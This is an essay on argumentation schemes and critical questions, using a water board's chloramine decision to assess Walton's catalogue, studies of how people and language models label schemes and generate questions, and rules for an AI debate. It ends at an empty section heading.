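The question "How can anyone be sure about something like this?" does not identify any part of the argument, so the manager cannot tell what he is supposed to defend.

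The objection "Experts are sometimes wrong" is true and concerns the inference, but it doesn't weaken the manager's argument. He claimed only that the chemist is presumably right, which already allows for the ordinary chance of error. The challenger would have to give some reason to think that this chemist is more likely than usual to be wrong on this subject.

The question "Is the supplier paying her?" also concerns the inference, and a "yes" would weaken the argument just as the consultant list would. The question fails because untrustworthiness is an exception and the challenger has nothing to suggest that it applies.

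This last result is uncomfortable, because the supplier might be paying the chemist, and the only record of it might be in the utility's files. Gordon and colleagues made trustworthiness an exception because evidence of bad behaviour is easier to find than proof that there was none. That is a good reason for making the challenger produce evidence of lying, but a poor one for requiring evidence of a payment, since the chemist knows who pays her and can say so. Their principle about access to evidence therefore suggests different burdens for different questions about trustworthiness. The manager would have to disclose the chemist's financial interests when asked, so the challenger could ask "Is the supplier paying her?" without evidence, but would still need evidence to ask "Is she a liar?"

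## Whether the standard questions cover the objections that matter

In a debate that uses critical questions, a bad argument will look safe if the debater defending it has answered all of them. This can happen because the right question was not on the list or because the argument's scheme was never a good way to reason.

### From surviving the questions to accepting the claim

Anyone who lets critical questions decide a debate relies on reasoning like this:

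1. The manager's argument fits a certain scheme.
2. The scheme is a good form of reasoning, so true premises give presumptive support to the conclusion.
3. The premises are true.
4. The scheme's critical questions cover every way in which an argument of this form can fail.
5. The manager has answered all of them well.
6. So the board should accept his conclusion for now.

Disagreement about which scheme an argument fits is a separate problem. The debate itself tests whether the argument's premises are true and whether the answers to the critical questions are good. But debaters would normally rely on the catalogue for the two weakest assumptions, that the scheme is a good one and that its list of questions is complete.

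Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, accepts a version of this reasoning for cogent schemes. If the answers to all the questions show that nothing defeats the argument, he writes, there is "simply no reason whatever to deny the conclusion". But he also complains that Walton never explains how to tell when a list of questions is complete. Blair's own account doesn't settle this either. He describes the questions as asking about conditions that tend to defeat arguments of a given kind, and a list of those conditions may omit the problem with a particular argument.

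Suppose the board replaces the chemist with a corrosion engineer. Last spring she ran chloraminated water through pipes from the older streets and found no lead. She is well qualified, the manager quotes her report accurately, she has no stake in the decision, her colleagues agree with her, and she has the measurements. The manager can answer all six questions about expert opinion well. But in the summer the utility began taking some of its water from a second, more acidic river, and that water will break down the crust in the pipes. None of the six questions covers whether the facts have changed since the expert looked. We could add a seventh that does, but someone could then invent a flawed argument that satisfies all seven.

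### What makes a scheme a good form of reasoning

Blair asks where the schemes in Walton's 1996 book get their authority. If they describe how people argue, that doesn't make the schemes good, since people often argue badly. If they prescribe how people should argue, somebody has to explain on what principles, and Blair could find no such explanation in the book.

Blair explains why it is unreasonable to resist a good presumptive argument. Someone who accepts the premises and the scheme but rejects the conclusion, without suggesting anything that might defeat it, must believe in a defeating circumstance for which she has no evidence. This doesn't explain which arguments are good. For that, Blair thinks each scheme needs its own justification. An expert's word counts because experts have knowledge, and nobody can know something that is false. Some analogies count because fairness requires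 us to treat similar cases similarly. For example, a driver stopped for speeding can point out that faster drivers got no ticket, although the officer can reply that this driver is the one he caught.

Blair admits that his account drastically oversimplifies expertise. Experts often assert things they merely believe, as the chemist did about lead. Still, a justification like this could help with the other weak premise by suggesting where to look for objections. If an expert's word counts because she knows the facts, then anything that could make her word differ from the facts is a possible objection. She may never have studied the subject, she may be lying, someone may have misreported her, or the facts may have changed since she looked, which is the objection that the six questions don't cover.

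In 2004, Wen Xue-Feng, a doctoral student in Guangzhou, asked Walton a similar question, about how he had constructed the schemes. *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* (Walton 2005) gives a fuller answer than he managed at the time. Logicians can justify ordinary modus ponens systematically, by defining "if" and showing that the form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The axioms of probability similarly justify inductive arguments. Walton concedes that no such widely accepted system justifies defeasible arguments, so he adds a pragmatic justification from case studies. Researchers collect real arguments from sources such as editorials and television news, record the exact words, and judge each argument strong, weak or fallacious in its context. They treat the patterns they find as hypotheses and refine them as more cases come in.

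This is a sensible way to build a catalogue, and Blair sees "no shame" in deriving schemes from arguments we find compelling. But it depends on the researchers' judgement of which arguments are strong, and it doesn't show how often claims that pass the questions are true.

### Lumer's count of invalid schemes

Lumer thinks the catalogue has no real theory behind it. He compares learning to argue from it with learning a language by memorising sentences with a few blanks instead of learning the grammar. He also went through the 2008 catalogue, in which he counted 104 schemes and subschemes, and asked of each whether meeting its conditions guarantees a conclusion that is acceptable, meaning true, close to the truth or probably true.

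| Lumer's verdict | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Valid in this sense | 25 |
| Deductively valid, but with a false premise | 4 |
| Invalid, but easy to repair by adding premises | 18 |
| Invalid and hard to repair | 57 |

Argument from expert opinion is one of the schemes that are easy to repair. Nearly all the schemes for analogy and practical reasoning are in the last group, which is a problem for the manager's other two reasons. Lumer considers a few entries, such as "everybody in this group accepts A, so A", to be plain fallacies.

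He repairs argument from position to know by adding two premises he thinks are missing. The first is that when an honest person asserts something within her competence, it is true in about 95 per cent of cases. The second is that the audience has no better information. The conclusion is then that the claim has a probability of 0.95.

Walton had rejected this approach because two such sources can contradict each other. If one makes A 95 per cent probable and the other does the same for not-A, the two probabilities add up to 1.9, when they must add up to 1. Lumer replies that the second source counts as better information, so the first calculation no longer applies and the audience must start again with all the evidence. Suppose the board had no view beforehand, and each source is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. For A to be true, the first source must be right and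 the second wrong, and for A to be false it must be the other way round. The probability of A is therefore

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

and the two witnesses cancel out. Lumer adds that Walton's own scheme does no better, because it supports both A and not-A without telling anyone what to do next.

The best reply to Lumer's count is that he judges the schemes without their critical questions. Part of his repair is to turn those questions into premises, which Carneades already does, so an argument from expert opinion in Carneades is much closer to his standard than the catalogue entry alone. The statistical premise would still be missing, but the board has no such figure for the chemist, and making up 95 per cent would not improve the argument. Blair's example of a doctor who has examined a patient's arthritic knee and prescribes the standard treatment shows that a presumption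 can be very strong without a number. The reply is weaker for the 57 schemes that are hard to repair. In the practical ones, a question about other consequences does not replace the missing premise that the good consequences outweigh the bad.

Lumer also denies that a dialogue can make an argument good. If the manager's argument is bad, it is equally bad whether a credulous board asks nothing or a cleverer one finds the flaw. Lumer does value the questions as prompts that direct people to the usual weak points. This view seems right, and it limits what a debate can show, because how far we can trust an argument that survives questioning depends on how good the questioner was at finding flaws.

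The critical questions are also unevenly distributed. Of the 104 entries, 49 have none, while others have as many as seven. Lumer sorted the questions by what they test, and his categories total 168. Of these, 64 ask about exceptions, 52 ask whether a premise is true and 29 ask what supports a premise. Only three ask for reasons to think that the conclusion is false. He counts questions about an action's side effects as questions about exceptions, so a challenger using the catalogue can still reach the lead pipes through practical reasoning. But the catalogue rarely prompts a challenger to build a separate argument against the conclusion, which is often the strongest reply.

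### When the questions can stop

Walton calls the lack of a clear stopping point for critical questions the completeness problem, and says nobody has fully solved it. If a scheme is always open to further questions, it is hard to see how its premises can support its conclusion.

He proposes that an appeal to an expert stay open to questioning until the dialogue reaches its closing stage, and when that happens depends on the kind of dialogue. On this view, the traditional fallacy of appealing to authority is typically that of cutting off the questions too soon. The proposal suits a water board, which has to vote at some point and can reopen the matter if new evidence comes in. But it only settles when people are allowed to stop asking, which could be before anyone has asked about pipes. In an AI debate the closing stage is the last turn, so a proponent could benefit from giving long answers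 that use up the challenger's time.

Lumer's repaired scheme has the same problem in its premise about better information. A board that has never heard of lead pipes has no better information than the chemist's word, so the premise is true for them. They would be reasoning properly from what they know, but lead would still end up in the water. Any argument short of proof depends on someone noticing what is missing, so this problem is not unique to Walton's lists.

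The broadest questions on those lists are meant to avoid the problem by asking whether there is anything else, such as other goals or causes. Pyon and Ri (2022), in *A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, point out that such questions burden the two sides unequally, because the challenger needs only one example while the proponent has to show that none exists. They suggest replacing "Are there other goals?" with a question about a particular goal, so that either side can support its answer with an argument. Alternatively, the proponent can list the possibilities and rule them out one by one.

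Specific questions make the exchange fairer but can make the list less complete. The general question "Does switching to chloramine have other consequences?" might prompt a board member to think of the pipes. "Will chloramine break down the crust in the lead pipes?" gives the manager something definite to answer, but only someone who has already thought of the pipes can ask it. The general question is better as a private prompt for the challenger, who can then ask the manager a specific one.

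Pyon and Ri would also attach schemes to each critical question, so that a debater can see what kinds of argument would support an answer. For example, to show that the chemist is trustworthy, the manager could cite a colleague in a position to know. That argument has critical questions of its own, so the network makes the debate easier to continue but does not provide a stopping point.

### Catalogue questions and model-written questions

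People can also check whether the list is complete by comparing it with questions from other sources. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, made the first such comparison with language models. They took 21 interventions, meaning stretches of speech by one debater, from the 2016 US election debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. Earlier annotators had marked the arguments in these texts with their schemes. Filling in the catalogue's templates for 51 arguments produced 129 questions. Two models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, then generated 495 candidate questions from the same texts.

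Most of the candidate questions were poor. The researchers discarded 187 because they introduced new topics, attacked claims the speaker had not made, could apply to any argument, or had some other fault, such as not being questions at all. Giving the models a definition of critical questions made their output worse. With Zephyr, the share of relevant questions fell from 68 to 29 per cent, and a third of its output was questions like "What assumptions is the argument making?"

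The researchers then matched the remaining questions to particular arguments and checked whether an answer to each question could make the argument less acceptable. This left 137 different questions, which formed 207 valid question-argument pairs because some applied to more than one argument. Only 52 of the pairs, about a quarter, matched a question from the catalogue. The models also missed many of the catalogue's questions, since those 52 matches leave at least 77 of the 129 without a counterpart.

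The two sets also contained different kinds of question:

| What the question is about | Catalogue questions | Valid model questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| The link from premises to conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions | 0% | 16% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| The source | 11% | 3% |
| Alternatives | 5% | 3% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

The models' questions about definitions would be useful to the water board. When the manager says the chemist considers chloramine "safe for the town's water", someone could ask what "safe" means and whether that accounts for lead at the tap. But the models rarely asked about exceptions or the source of a claim, which the expert opinion list covers well.

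This result is good evidence that neither source is complete, and the researchers sensibly used both when they built a larger dataset. It does not mean that the catalogue misses three quarters of the objections that matter. The sample was small and covered only the 18 most frequent schemes. A question counted as valid if its answer could weaken the argument at all, so trivial and decisive doubts counted equally.

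### Five grounds for calling a question invalid

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presents that dataset. Its 220 interventions now include online comments about airline policies and posts from Reddit, and its 4,976 questions come from the catalogue's templates and from Llama 3. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation labelled each question. They called 60.9 per cent useful, because the answer could challenge an argument in the text, and 23.2 per cent unhelpful, because the question was valid but unlikely to challenge anything. They labelled the other 15.9 per cent invalid and had to choose one of five reasons for each. The examples below are replies to the manager's claim that the chemist considers chloramine safe for the town's water.

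| Why the question is invalid | Example |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning is wrong | "Why does the chemist think lead is harmless?" (She never said so.) |
| It is unrelated to the text | "When will the utility repair the road to the plant?" |
| It introduces a concept that is not in the text | "Do our older streets have lead pipes?" |
| It is so general that it fits any text | "What is the manager assuming?" |
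| It does not criticise any argument | "Who did the manager say had approved it?" |

These five grounds amount to a definition of an illegitimate challenge, and people have tried out that definition on thousands of questions. Most of it would suit a debate, where a challenger should not get credit for attacking something the manager never said.

Rejecting questions that introduce new concepts would serve the water board badly, however, because the problem is that nobody has mentioned the pipes. Calvo Figueras and Agerri rejected such questions because they wanted models to question a text without relying on outside knowledge, and they worried that new topics would bring in a model's biases. A debate needs outside knowledge, so it should let the challenger bring up the pipes as long as she explains why they matter.

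The annotators' agreement was moderate. In the last of three rounds of work on the guidelines, two of them labelled the same 250 questions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. This statistic corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If each label were as common in that round as in the whole dataset, pₑ would be about 0.45, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean the annotators gave the same label to about three questions in four. Disagreement between referees at that rate would noticeably affect who wins a debate.

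Models did much worse. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models to label questions from the guidelines alone, none reached a kappa above 0.1 with human judgement. Rewording the instructions, adding examples and fine-tuning the models barely helped. Claude did better, at 0.57, when it only had to match a question to one in the dataset that asked for the same information, which didn't require judging whether either was any good. All these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have come out since. The old results may no longer hold, so the test is worth repeating before using a current model to referee challenges.

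The researchers also asked eleven models to write three questions for each of 34 interventions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score, with about 57 per cent of its questions counted as useful. This is probably an underestimate, because any question with no match in the dataset counted as not useful.

However, a high score would not prove that a model had covered the important objections. About half the questions from two of the models followed one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence the speaker had for a claim. Claude also often asked for evidence, but it was better at choosing which claim to question. A challenger who asks for evidence three times may get three useful labels without raising the most important objection. A direct test of coverage would use arguments with known flaws, such as the 2000 case for chloramine in Washington, which overlooked its effect on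 the pipes, and check whether the questions lead people to those flaws.

### Whether giving a model the scheme helps

A shared task in 2025 on writing useful questions for those 34 interventions drew thirteen submissions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, in which one model writes several candidate questions and another picks the best three. Before the competition, the team used 79 other interventions to test whether telling the models which schemes a text contains and what the standard questions are helps.

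| What the question-writing model received | Useful questions after selection |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All the text's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| Each scheme in a separate prompt | 51.6% |
| One prompt without schemes and one with them, results merged | 62.4% |

Schemes on their own did not help, and working through them one at a time made the results worse. The best result came from merging questions written with and without schemes, which fits the earlier finding that the catalogue and the models cover different objections. In the merged version, 81 per cent of the selected questions came from the prompt with schemes.

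The advantage of merging is uncertain, because each row of the table is based on 237 questions, three for each of 79 interventions, and a gap of five points could well be chance. The merged version may also have benefited from giving the selecting model twice as many candidates, although generating even more did not help in another of the team's tests. The experiment offers some support for using schemes as an extra source of questions, but none for using them as the only source.

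In the competition, the team's three entries scored between 36 and 50 per cent for usefulness under automatic scoring. After the organisers judged the unmatched questions by hand, the best entry scored 67.6 per cent.

Favero and colleagues had a small model write eight questions for each intervention, then compared three ways of picking three of them. Random choice gave 55.9 per cent useful questions, and selection by another model gave 59.3. A perfect selector with access to the labels would have reached 93.5. So the small model had nearly always written enough useful questions, but the selecting model was hardly better than chance at recognising them. In the water board example, a challenger with this weakness might write down the question about the pipes and then ask about something else.

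## Whether people and models assign the same scheme to an argument

Suppose the manager tells the board, "The engineers in the next town switched to chloramine two years ago and they say it is safe, so we can switch too." One board member takes this as an argument from expert opinion. She asks questions such as whether the engineers are qualified, whether lead at the tap is within their field, and whether they are honest. The manager has good answers, because one of the engineers is a corrosion specialist who has tested kitchen taps since the switch. Another board member takes it as an argument from analogy. He first asks whether the two towns differ in any way that matters, and they do, because only the manager's town has lead pipes.

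The first board member could still find the problem through the opinion question about what the experts asserted, because they asserted only that chloramine is safe in their own town. But she would have to notice for herself that the manager has moved from "safe there" to "safe here", whereas the analogy list includes a question about that step.

Both readings are possible because the manager left a premise unstated. The argument would clearly be from expert opinion if he had added "and they know about water", and clearly an analogy if he had added "and their town is just like ours".

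The label would also affect any score based on the critical questions. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning behind AI agents' decisions, uses an argument's scheme to select the questions and bases part of its score on the share of applicable questions that have answers. If the first board member misses the problem, the manager has answered all six questions on that member's list but only two of the three on the second member's, although he has said the same thing in both cases.

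### Two election studies

In 2013 Hansen and Walton published a study of a provincial election in Ontario. Six coders sorted 256 arguments from newspaper reports into fourteen schemes or "none of the above". According to Lawrence and colleagues, the four non-experts found some of the arguments hard to classify, and the two experts in argumentation theory sometimes did too.

The coders had difficulty distinguishing two schemes, argument from inconsistency and circumstantial *ad hominem*. In both, the speaker points out that someone's position conflicts with an earlier commitment, but only the *ad hominem* includes the conclusion that the person has a defect of character. "The manager opposed chloramine last year" is an argument from inconsistency. Adding "so he is a hypocrite and we shouldn't listen to him" makes it a circumstantial *ad hominem*. Speakers often leave that conclusion unstated,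 and the coders then had to guess whether they meant it.

Visser and colleagues gave their annotators an easier task. Earlier annotators had already marked the 505 places in the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 where a speaker gave a reason for a claim, so the two new annotators only had to choose a label for each. Both had training in argument analysis and already knew the schemes. They could use any of the 60 main schemes in the 2008 catalogue, about four times as many as the Ontario coders had. They left only 14 of the 505 unclassified, under 3 per cent.

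Each annotator labelled a random 55 per cent of the inferences, so about a tenth of the inferences received two labels. On these, the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.723. *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same work, gives the same figure. If each label was as common among these inferences as in the whole debate, chance agreement would be about 7 per cent, and the annotators would have chosen the same label about 74 per cent of the time.

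That is good agreement for a choice among 60 labels, but the overlap was only about 52 inferences, or 10.2 per cent of the 505. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa runs from 0.6 to 0.85. The whole debate contained only three arguments from expert opinion and eight from analogy, so the overlap probably included none from expert opinion and perhaps one from analogy. The study therefore gives almost no information about how well people agree on these two schemes, which are among the three that the water board needs most.

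Even if two board members labelled the manager's three reasons independently and agreed as often as these annotators did, they would give all three the same labels only about 40 per cent of the time (0.74³). The rest of the time, they would use different critical questions for at least one reason.

### When annotators have to find the arguments themselves

Agreement was much lower in a Swedish study, *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez, 2019). Two linguistics master's students looked for arguments in 30 newspaper editorials from 1973 and labeled them using the 30 most common schemes. They had almost no guidance beyond the published descriptions of the schemes, a practice round on three editorials and a discussion of their differences.

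One student found 345 arguments and the other found 195. They marked the same conclusion 71 times but chose the same scheme in only nine of those cases. This is partly because two people can mark the same conclusion and have different arguments for it in mind. The students shared at least one premise in only 20 of the 71 cases, but even in those 20 they chose the same scheme just twice. In one editorial, both students took the statement that energy is not unlimited as a reason to economise, but one called this an argument from consequences and the other an argument from sign.

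The students also favoured different schemes. The first used "argument from evidence to a hypothesis" 105 times, and the second used it six times. The second preferred "argument from correlation to cause", using it 42 times to the first student's five. Both schemes concern events that go together, and Lindahl and colleagues suggest that one might be a subset of the other. If the students were board members, the first would keep asking what else could explain the evidence, and the second would keep asking whether the correlation was real.

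The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause of the gap. The annotators of the American debate had more expertise, worked on arguments that someone else had already marked, and had a decision tree to guide them. If each side in a debate stated its premises and conclusion separately, the judges would also have arguments that were already marked, but they would lack the annotators' expertise if they were members of the public.

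### A key made of yes-or-no choices

The decision tree works like the keys biologists use to identify plants or insects. The annotator answers a series of two-choice questions, and each answer leads to another question or to the name of a scheme. The first question is whether the argument depends on a source, such as a person's opinion or character.

One of the inferences in the debate was Hillary Clinton's argument for banning gun sales to people on the terrorist watch list, on the ground that anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. Lawrence and colleagues trace its path through the tree:

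1. The argument does not depend on a source's opinion or character.
2. Its conclusion is about a course of action.
3. The reason for the action is something other than its outcome.
4. The argument compares the action with a similar or alternative one.
5. It makes that comparison directly.

This leads to "practical reasoning from analogy", one of the catalogue's composite schemes. Visser and colleagues later rewrote the tree as a numbered list, the Argument Scheme Key, which they hope people without training could use. Lawrence, Visser and Reed (2019) built the key into OVA, a widely used program for analysing arguments, and describe the work in *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes*.

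The key makes disagreements easier to trace, because two annotators can compare their answers and see where they first differ. The board members who disagreed about the engineers next door would find that they had answered the first question differently. One thought the argument depended on the engineers' word, and the other thought it depended on what had happened in their town. They could then ask the manager which he meant.

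An early mistake, however, puts every later question on the wrong branch. The wording of the conclusion can also mislead an annotator. If the manager concludes that the board should switch, his comparison with the neighbouring town is about a course of action, and the key leads towards practical reasoning from analogy. If he concludes that the switch will do no harm, the conclusion is a prediction and that branch no longer applies. A board using the key should therefore settle the exact conclusion before anyone starts answering the questions.

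Visser and colleagues credit the tree with producing reliable labels. This is plausible, since most earlier projects that used Walton's schemes either reached low agreement or used only a few labels. But nobody in the study labelled the same arguments without the tree, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the tree and how much from the annotators' training.

### The Periodic Table of Arguments

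Walton's catalogue grew out of examples, which is one reason its entries overlap. Other researchers have written small sets of schemes for one subject, such as ten for research articles in genetics. Jean Wagemans, who reorganised the critical questions about experts, instead derives his types from a few general distinctions. His Periodic Table of Arguments classifies an argument by three independent choices.

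The first choice is whether the argument is first-order or second-order. A first-order argument connects two simple statements. Visser and colleagues give the example of concluding that a suspect was driving fast because his tyres left rubber on the road. In a second-order argument, at least one of the statements is about another whole statement. "We only use 10% of our brain, because that was said by Einstein" is second-order, since its premise is about its conclusion.

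For the second choice, every statement is divided into a subject and a predicate, which is whatever is attributed to the subject. In a predicate argument, the premise and the conclusion have the same subject but different predicates ("*a* is X, because *a* is Y"). In a subject argument, they have the same predicate but different subjects ("*a* is X, because *b* is X").

The third choice is whether each statement is one of fact, value or policy. The conclusion can be any of the three and so can the premise, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The number of types is therefore

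2 × 2 × 9 = 36

Wagemans's system labels Clinton's argument about guns "1 pre PV", meaning a first-order predicate argument with a policy as its conclusion (forbid these people to buy guns) and a value judgement as its premise (they are too dangerous). Walton's label, practical reasoning from analogy, highlights the comparison between flying and buying a gun. Wagemans's label omits that comparison, but it shows that anyone disputing the premise will have to argue about how dangerous is too dangerous.

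The manager's three reasons also fall into different parts of the table:

| The manager's reason | Walton's scheme | What stays the same | Wagemans's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead will not rise, because the chemist says it won't | Expert opinion | The statement about lead, which the premise comments on | Second-order predicate, fact from fact |
| Our taps will stay free of lead, because the next town's did | Analogy | The predicate, "free of lead" | First-order subject, fact from fact |
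| We should switch, because switching reduces by-products | Consequences | The subject, switching | First-order predicate, policy from fact |

Two trained annotators also applied this system to the same debate between Clinton and Trump. Their kappa for the complete label was 0.689, based on 10.4 per cent of the inferences, or about 53. The difference from the 0.723 for Walton's schemes is far too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

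Each of the three choices has its own kappa as well:

| Choice | Kappa | Share labelled twice |
|---|---|---|
| First-order or second-order | 0.658 | 10.0% of inferences |
| Predicate or subject | 0.851 | 10.0% of inferences |
| Fact, value or policy | 0.778 | 13.4% of statements |

The lowest of these kappas is misleading. The annotators agreed on 98.0 per cent of the arguments when they chose between first-order and second-order, but nearly all arguments in the debate are first-order, so chance agreement was very high. The sample had about 50 arguments, so they disagreed on only one. The formula gives the published kappa if both annotators called exactly one other argument second-order, and without the single disagreement it would have given 1.

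Annotators had trouble choosing between fact and value. Trump said that Clinton "has the man that set up the illegal server taking the Fifth Amendment", meaning that the man had refused to testify. One annotator classified this as a statement of fact, because the refusal is an event, and the other as a statement of value, because "illegal" is a judgement. "Chloramine is safe" would cause the same difficulty on the water board.

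In theory the table covers every argument, but it left 85 of the 505 inferences unclassified, compared with 14 for Walton's catalogue. An argument gets no type if any part of its classification fails. Most failures came in choosing between predicate and subject, which failed 73 times because people in a live debate rarely speak in sentences with a clear subject and predicate. Wagemans and Visser have since revised the instructions for this step.

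### Specific labels and broad ones

A very specific label is useful because it comes with specific questions. The label "argument from expert opinion" prompts the board to ask whether the claim is in the expert's field, while a broad label such as "argument that relies on a source" would only remind it to check the source. But having more labels also gives two people more chances to choose different ones.

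In the Swedish study, Lindahl and colleagues later combined the schemes into the broader groups that the 2008 catalogue suggests. This raised the number of matches from nine to 17 of the 71 shared conclusions, or about a quarter. Many of the remaining mismatches were between argument from consequences and argument from popular practice, which belong to different groups. For example, when an editorial called high unemployment unacceptable and concluded that creating jobs was the most important task, one student saw an argument about consequences and the other saw one about what most people accept.

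Annotators can also disagree when the labels are broad. Visser and colleagues mention a project on student essays that used only three schemes (policy, causal and sample), where kappas ranged from 0.364 to 0.848. In another project, based on a different theory of schemes, non-experts with minimal training had a kappa of 0.1. More training and better guidelines raised it to 0.307.

The Periodic Table's most common type in the debate is a first-order predicate argument from one value judgement to another. It covers 78 inferences, which fall under at least fifteen of Walton's schemes, including argument from example, argument from sign and personal attack. A judge who knew only this broad type would not know which scheme's questions to use. Wagemans allows for this by letting each type contain any number of more familiar subtypes. For example, an argument from one fact to another might be an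 argument from sign, from cause or from effect. Annotators who needed those subtypes would face some of the same difficult choices as before.

As a compromise, Lawrence and colleagues suggest using the more specific label only when there is no doubt that it applies, and the broader one otherwise. If it isn't clear whether a speaker meant a personal attack, the annotator can label the argument as one from inconsistent commitment, which includes the circumstantial *ad hominem* as a special case. Lawrence and colleagues also propose "identification conditions", short lists of what a text must contain before a label applies. For the circumstantial *ad hominem*, the speaker must, among other things, attack the arguer's character over an alleged inconsistency in order to discredit the argument.

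This works when one scheme contains the other. Neither expert opinion nor analogy contains the other, so the board would do better to give the remark about the engineers next door both labels and ask both sets of questions, though it would then have nine questions to ask instead of three or six. *R-Debater* (2025), a system that generates debate speeches, allows more than one label. It instructs a language model to list every scheme in a speaker's turn and to give a short reason for each, citing evidence from the turn.

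Kappa is also not quite the right measure for a debate, because it treats all mismatches between labels as equally bad. If one board member calls the by-products argument practical reasoning and another calls it an argument from consequences, both lists will prompt them to ask about side effects, so both can find the lead. The confusion between expert opinion and analogy is much more serious. A better test would count how often two judges who choose different labels still ask the question that exposes the flaw.

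### Language models as labellers

If software could label arguments reliably, every judge could start from the same label. A debate would need software that can choose among dozens of schemes, but early programs handled only a few. In 2011 Feng and Hirst trained a classifier on the five most common schemes in one collection of arguments. Its accuracy was between 63 and 91 per cent when picking out one scheme from the rest, and between 80 and 94 per cent when telling two schemes apart.

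Several groups have since tried large language models. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) evaluated them systematically in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, and still considered the task under-explored. One obstacle has been the lack of labelled examples. *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (2025) introduced a set of 441 arguments from real dialogue, labelled with 24 schemes. This set averages only about 18 arguments per scheme, so the researchers first trained their models on a much larger set of textbook-like examples.

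According to slides by Ruiz-Dolz, one of the researchers, that larger set began with 1,902 arguments covering 20 schemes, 50 topics and both sides of each topic. A processed version has 23,771 arguments with parts left unstated, as in ordinary speech. This is a sensible way to prepare a model for remarks like the one about the engineers next door. But the real dialogue contains 24 schemes and the textbook set has 20, so at least four of the schemes people used had no textbook examples.

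*LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. GPT-4o and Claude, given the full guidelines for annotating Swedish texts, performed similarly to human annotators on all three tasks, one of which was labelling schemes. However, human agreement on such tasks is often only moderate, so a model can match human performance and still disagree with people frequently. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better, but there is no single right answer when two labels are equally defensible, as with the engineers next door.

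A single model would give every judge the same label, but if that label was poor, every judge would miss the same critical question. It would therefore help to know where a model goes wrong. In *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, Heinrich, Al Khatib and Stein (2025) compared choosing a scheme in one step with working through a decision tree. With the tree, they could identify which steps were hardest for each scheme. An argument could then be flagged for a second look whenever its label depended on one of those steps.

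It may also be a mistake to train models on a single agreed label. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) collected at least three annotations for each of 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. Annotators followed guidelines based on Walton's schemes to decide whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute some of the disagreement to the difficulty of the task and some to real differences in how people fill in what a writer leaves out. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the spread of annotators' labels did better than models trained only on the majority label, especially on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

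This test covered finding unstated parts, and the same method could also suit the further step of choosing a scheme. A model that reported "60 per cent expert opinion, 40 per cent analogy" for the manager's remark would be more useful to the board than one that reported only "expert opinion", because the board would know to ask about differences between the towns as well.

A reliable scheme label doesn't show whether an argument is good. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) argues that common tests of whether models can spot fallacies don't account for this. A fallacy usually has the form of a legitimate scheme but fails one of its critical questions. If a test only requires a model to name the fallacy in a text, and its examples of valid arguments don't include correct uses of the same schemes, the model can score well by recognising the scheme alone.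 In the water board example, such a model would correctly label both the chemist's and a corrosion engineer's claims about lead as arguments from expert opinion, but the board would still have to find out which of the two had studied pipes.

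## Rules for an AI debate in which every argument names its scheme

The rules for such a debate can be built almost entirely from existing work. Computer scientists have designed dialogue games in which asking a critical question is a move, and a standard format for argument diagrams already has a place for each argument's scheme. Irving and colleagues supply the judge and the single path through the tree of possible arguments, and Carneades provides a way to decide which side must produce evidence. Dealing with a debater that tries to win with a bad argument is harder.

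### Games in which a question is a move

A dialogue game is a set of rules for who may say what at each point in a conversation, and what each speaker is then committed to. In *Supporting Argumentation Schemes in Argumentative Dialogue Games*, Wells (2014) sorts such games by how well they handle schemes. Most can't handle them at all, and a few handle only one, such as the games that Atkinson and her colleagues wrote for practical reasoning. Wells found no game that could handle whichever scheme a player used without outside help, because the rules left human players or a separate program to recognise which scheme an argument fits.

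Chris Reed and Douglas Walton made the main attempt at a general game. In 2004 they took one of Walton's older games and added a move for posing a critical question. Reed and Walton (2007), in *Argumentation Schemes in Dialogue*, aimed for a system whose rules treat exceptions and assumptions differently, and in which asking a critical question temporarily defeats the argument. Tomić (2007), in *Commentary on Reed & Walton*, objects that a question alone does not carry enough information to defeat anything. Treating it as a defeat risks an appeal to ignorance, the fallacy of taking a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. Tomić would call the argument "criticized" until the arguer responds. This is the better rule for a debate, since the board learns nothing about the chemist from a bare question about her honesty.

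*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, a 2021 paper, describes a dialogue in which a planning program justifies its plan and the user chooses critical questions from a list that the system generates. The dialogue ends when the program can't construct an answer, when it has answered every question, or when the user has nothing more to ask. If a user at a water board stops early because she hasn't thought to ask about the pipes, the plan will look as safe as one that has held up under every question.

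### Keeping a record of the argument

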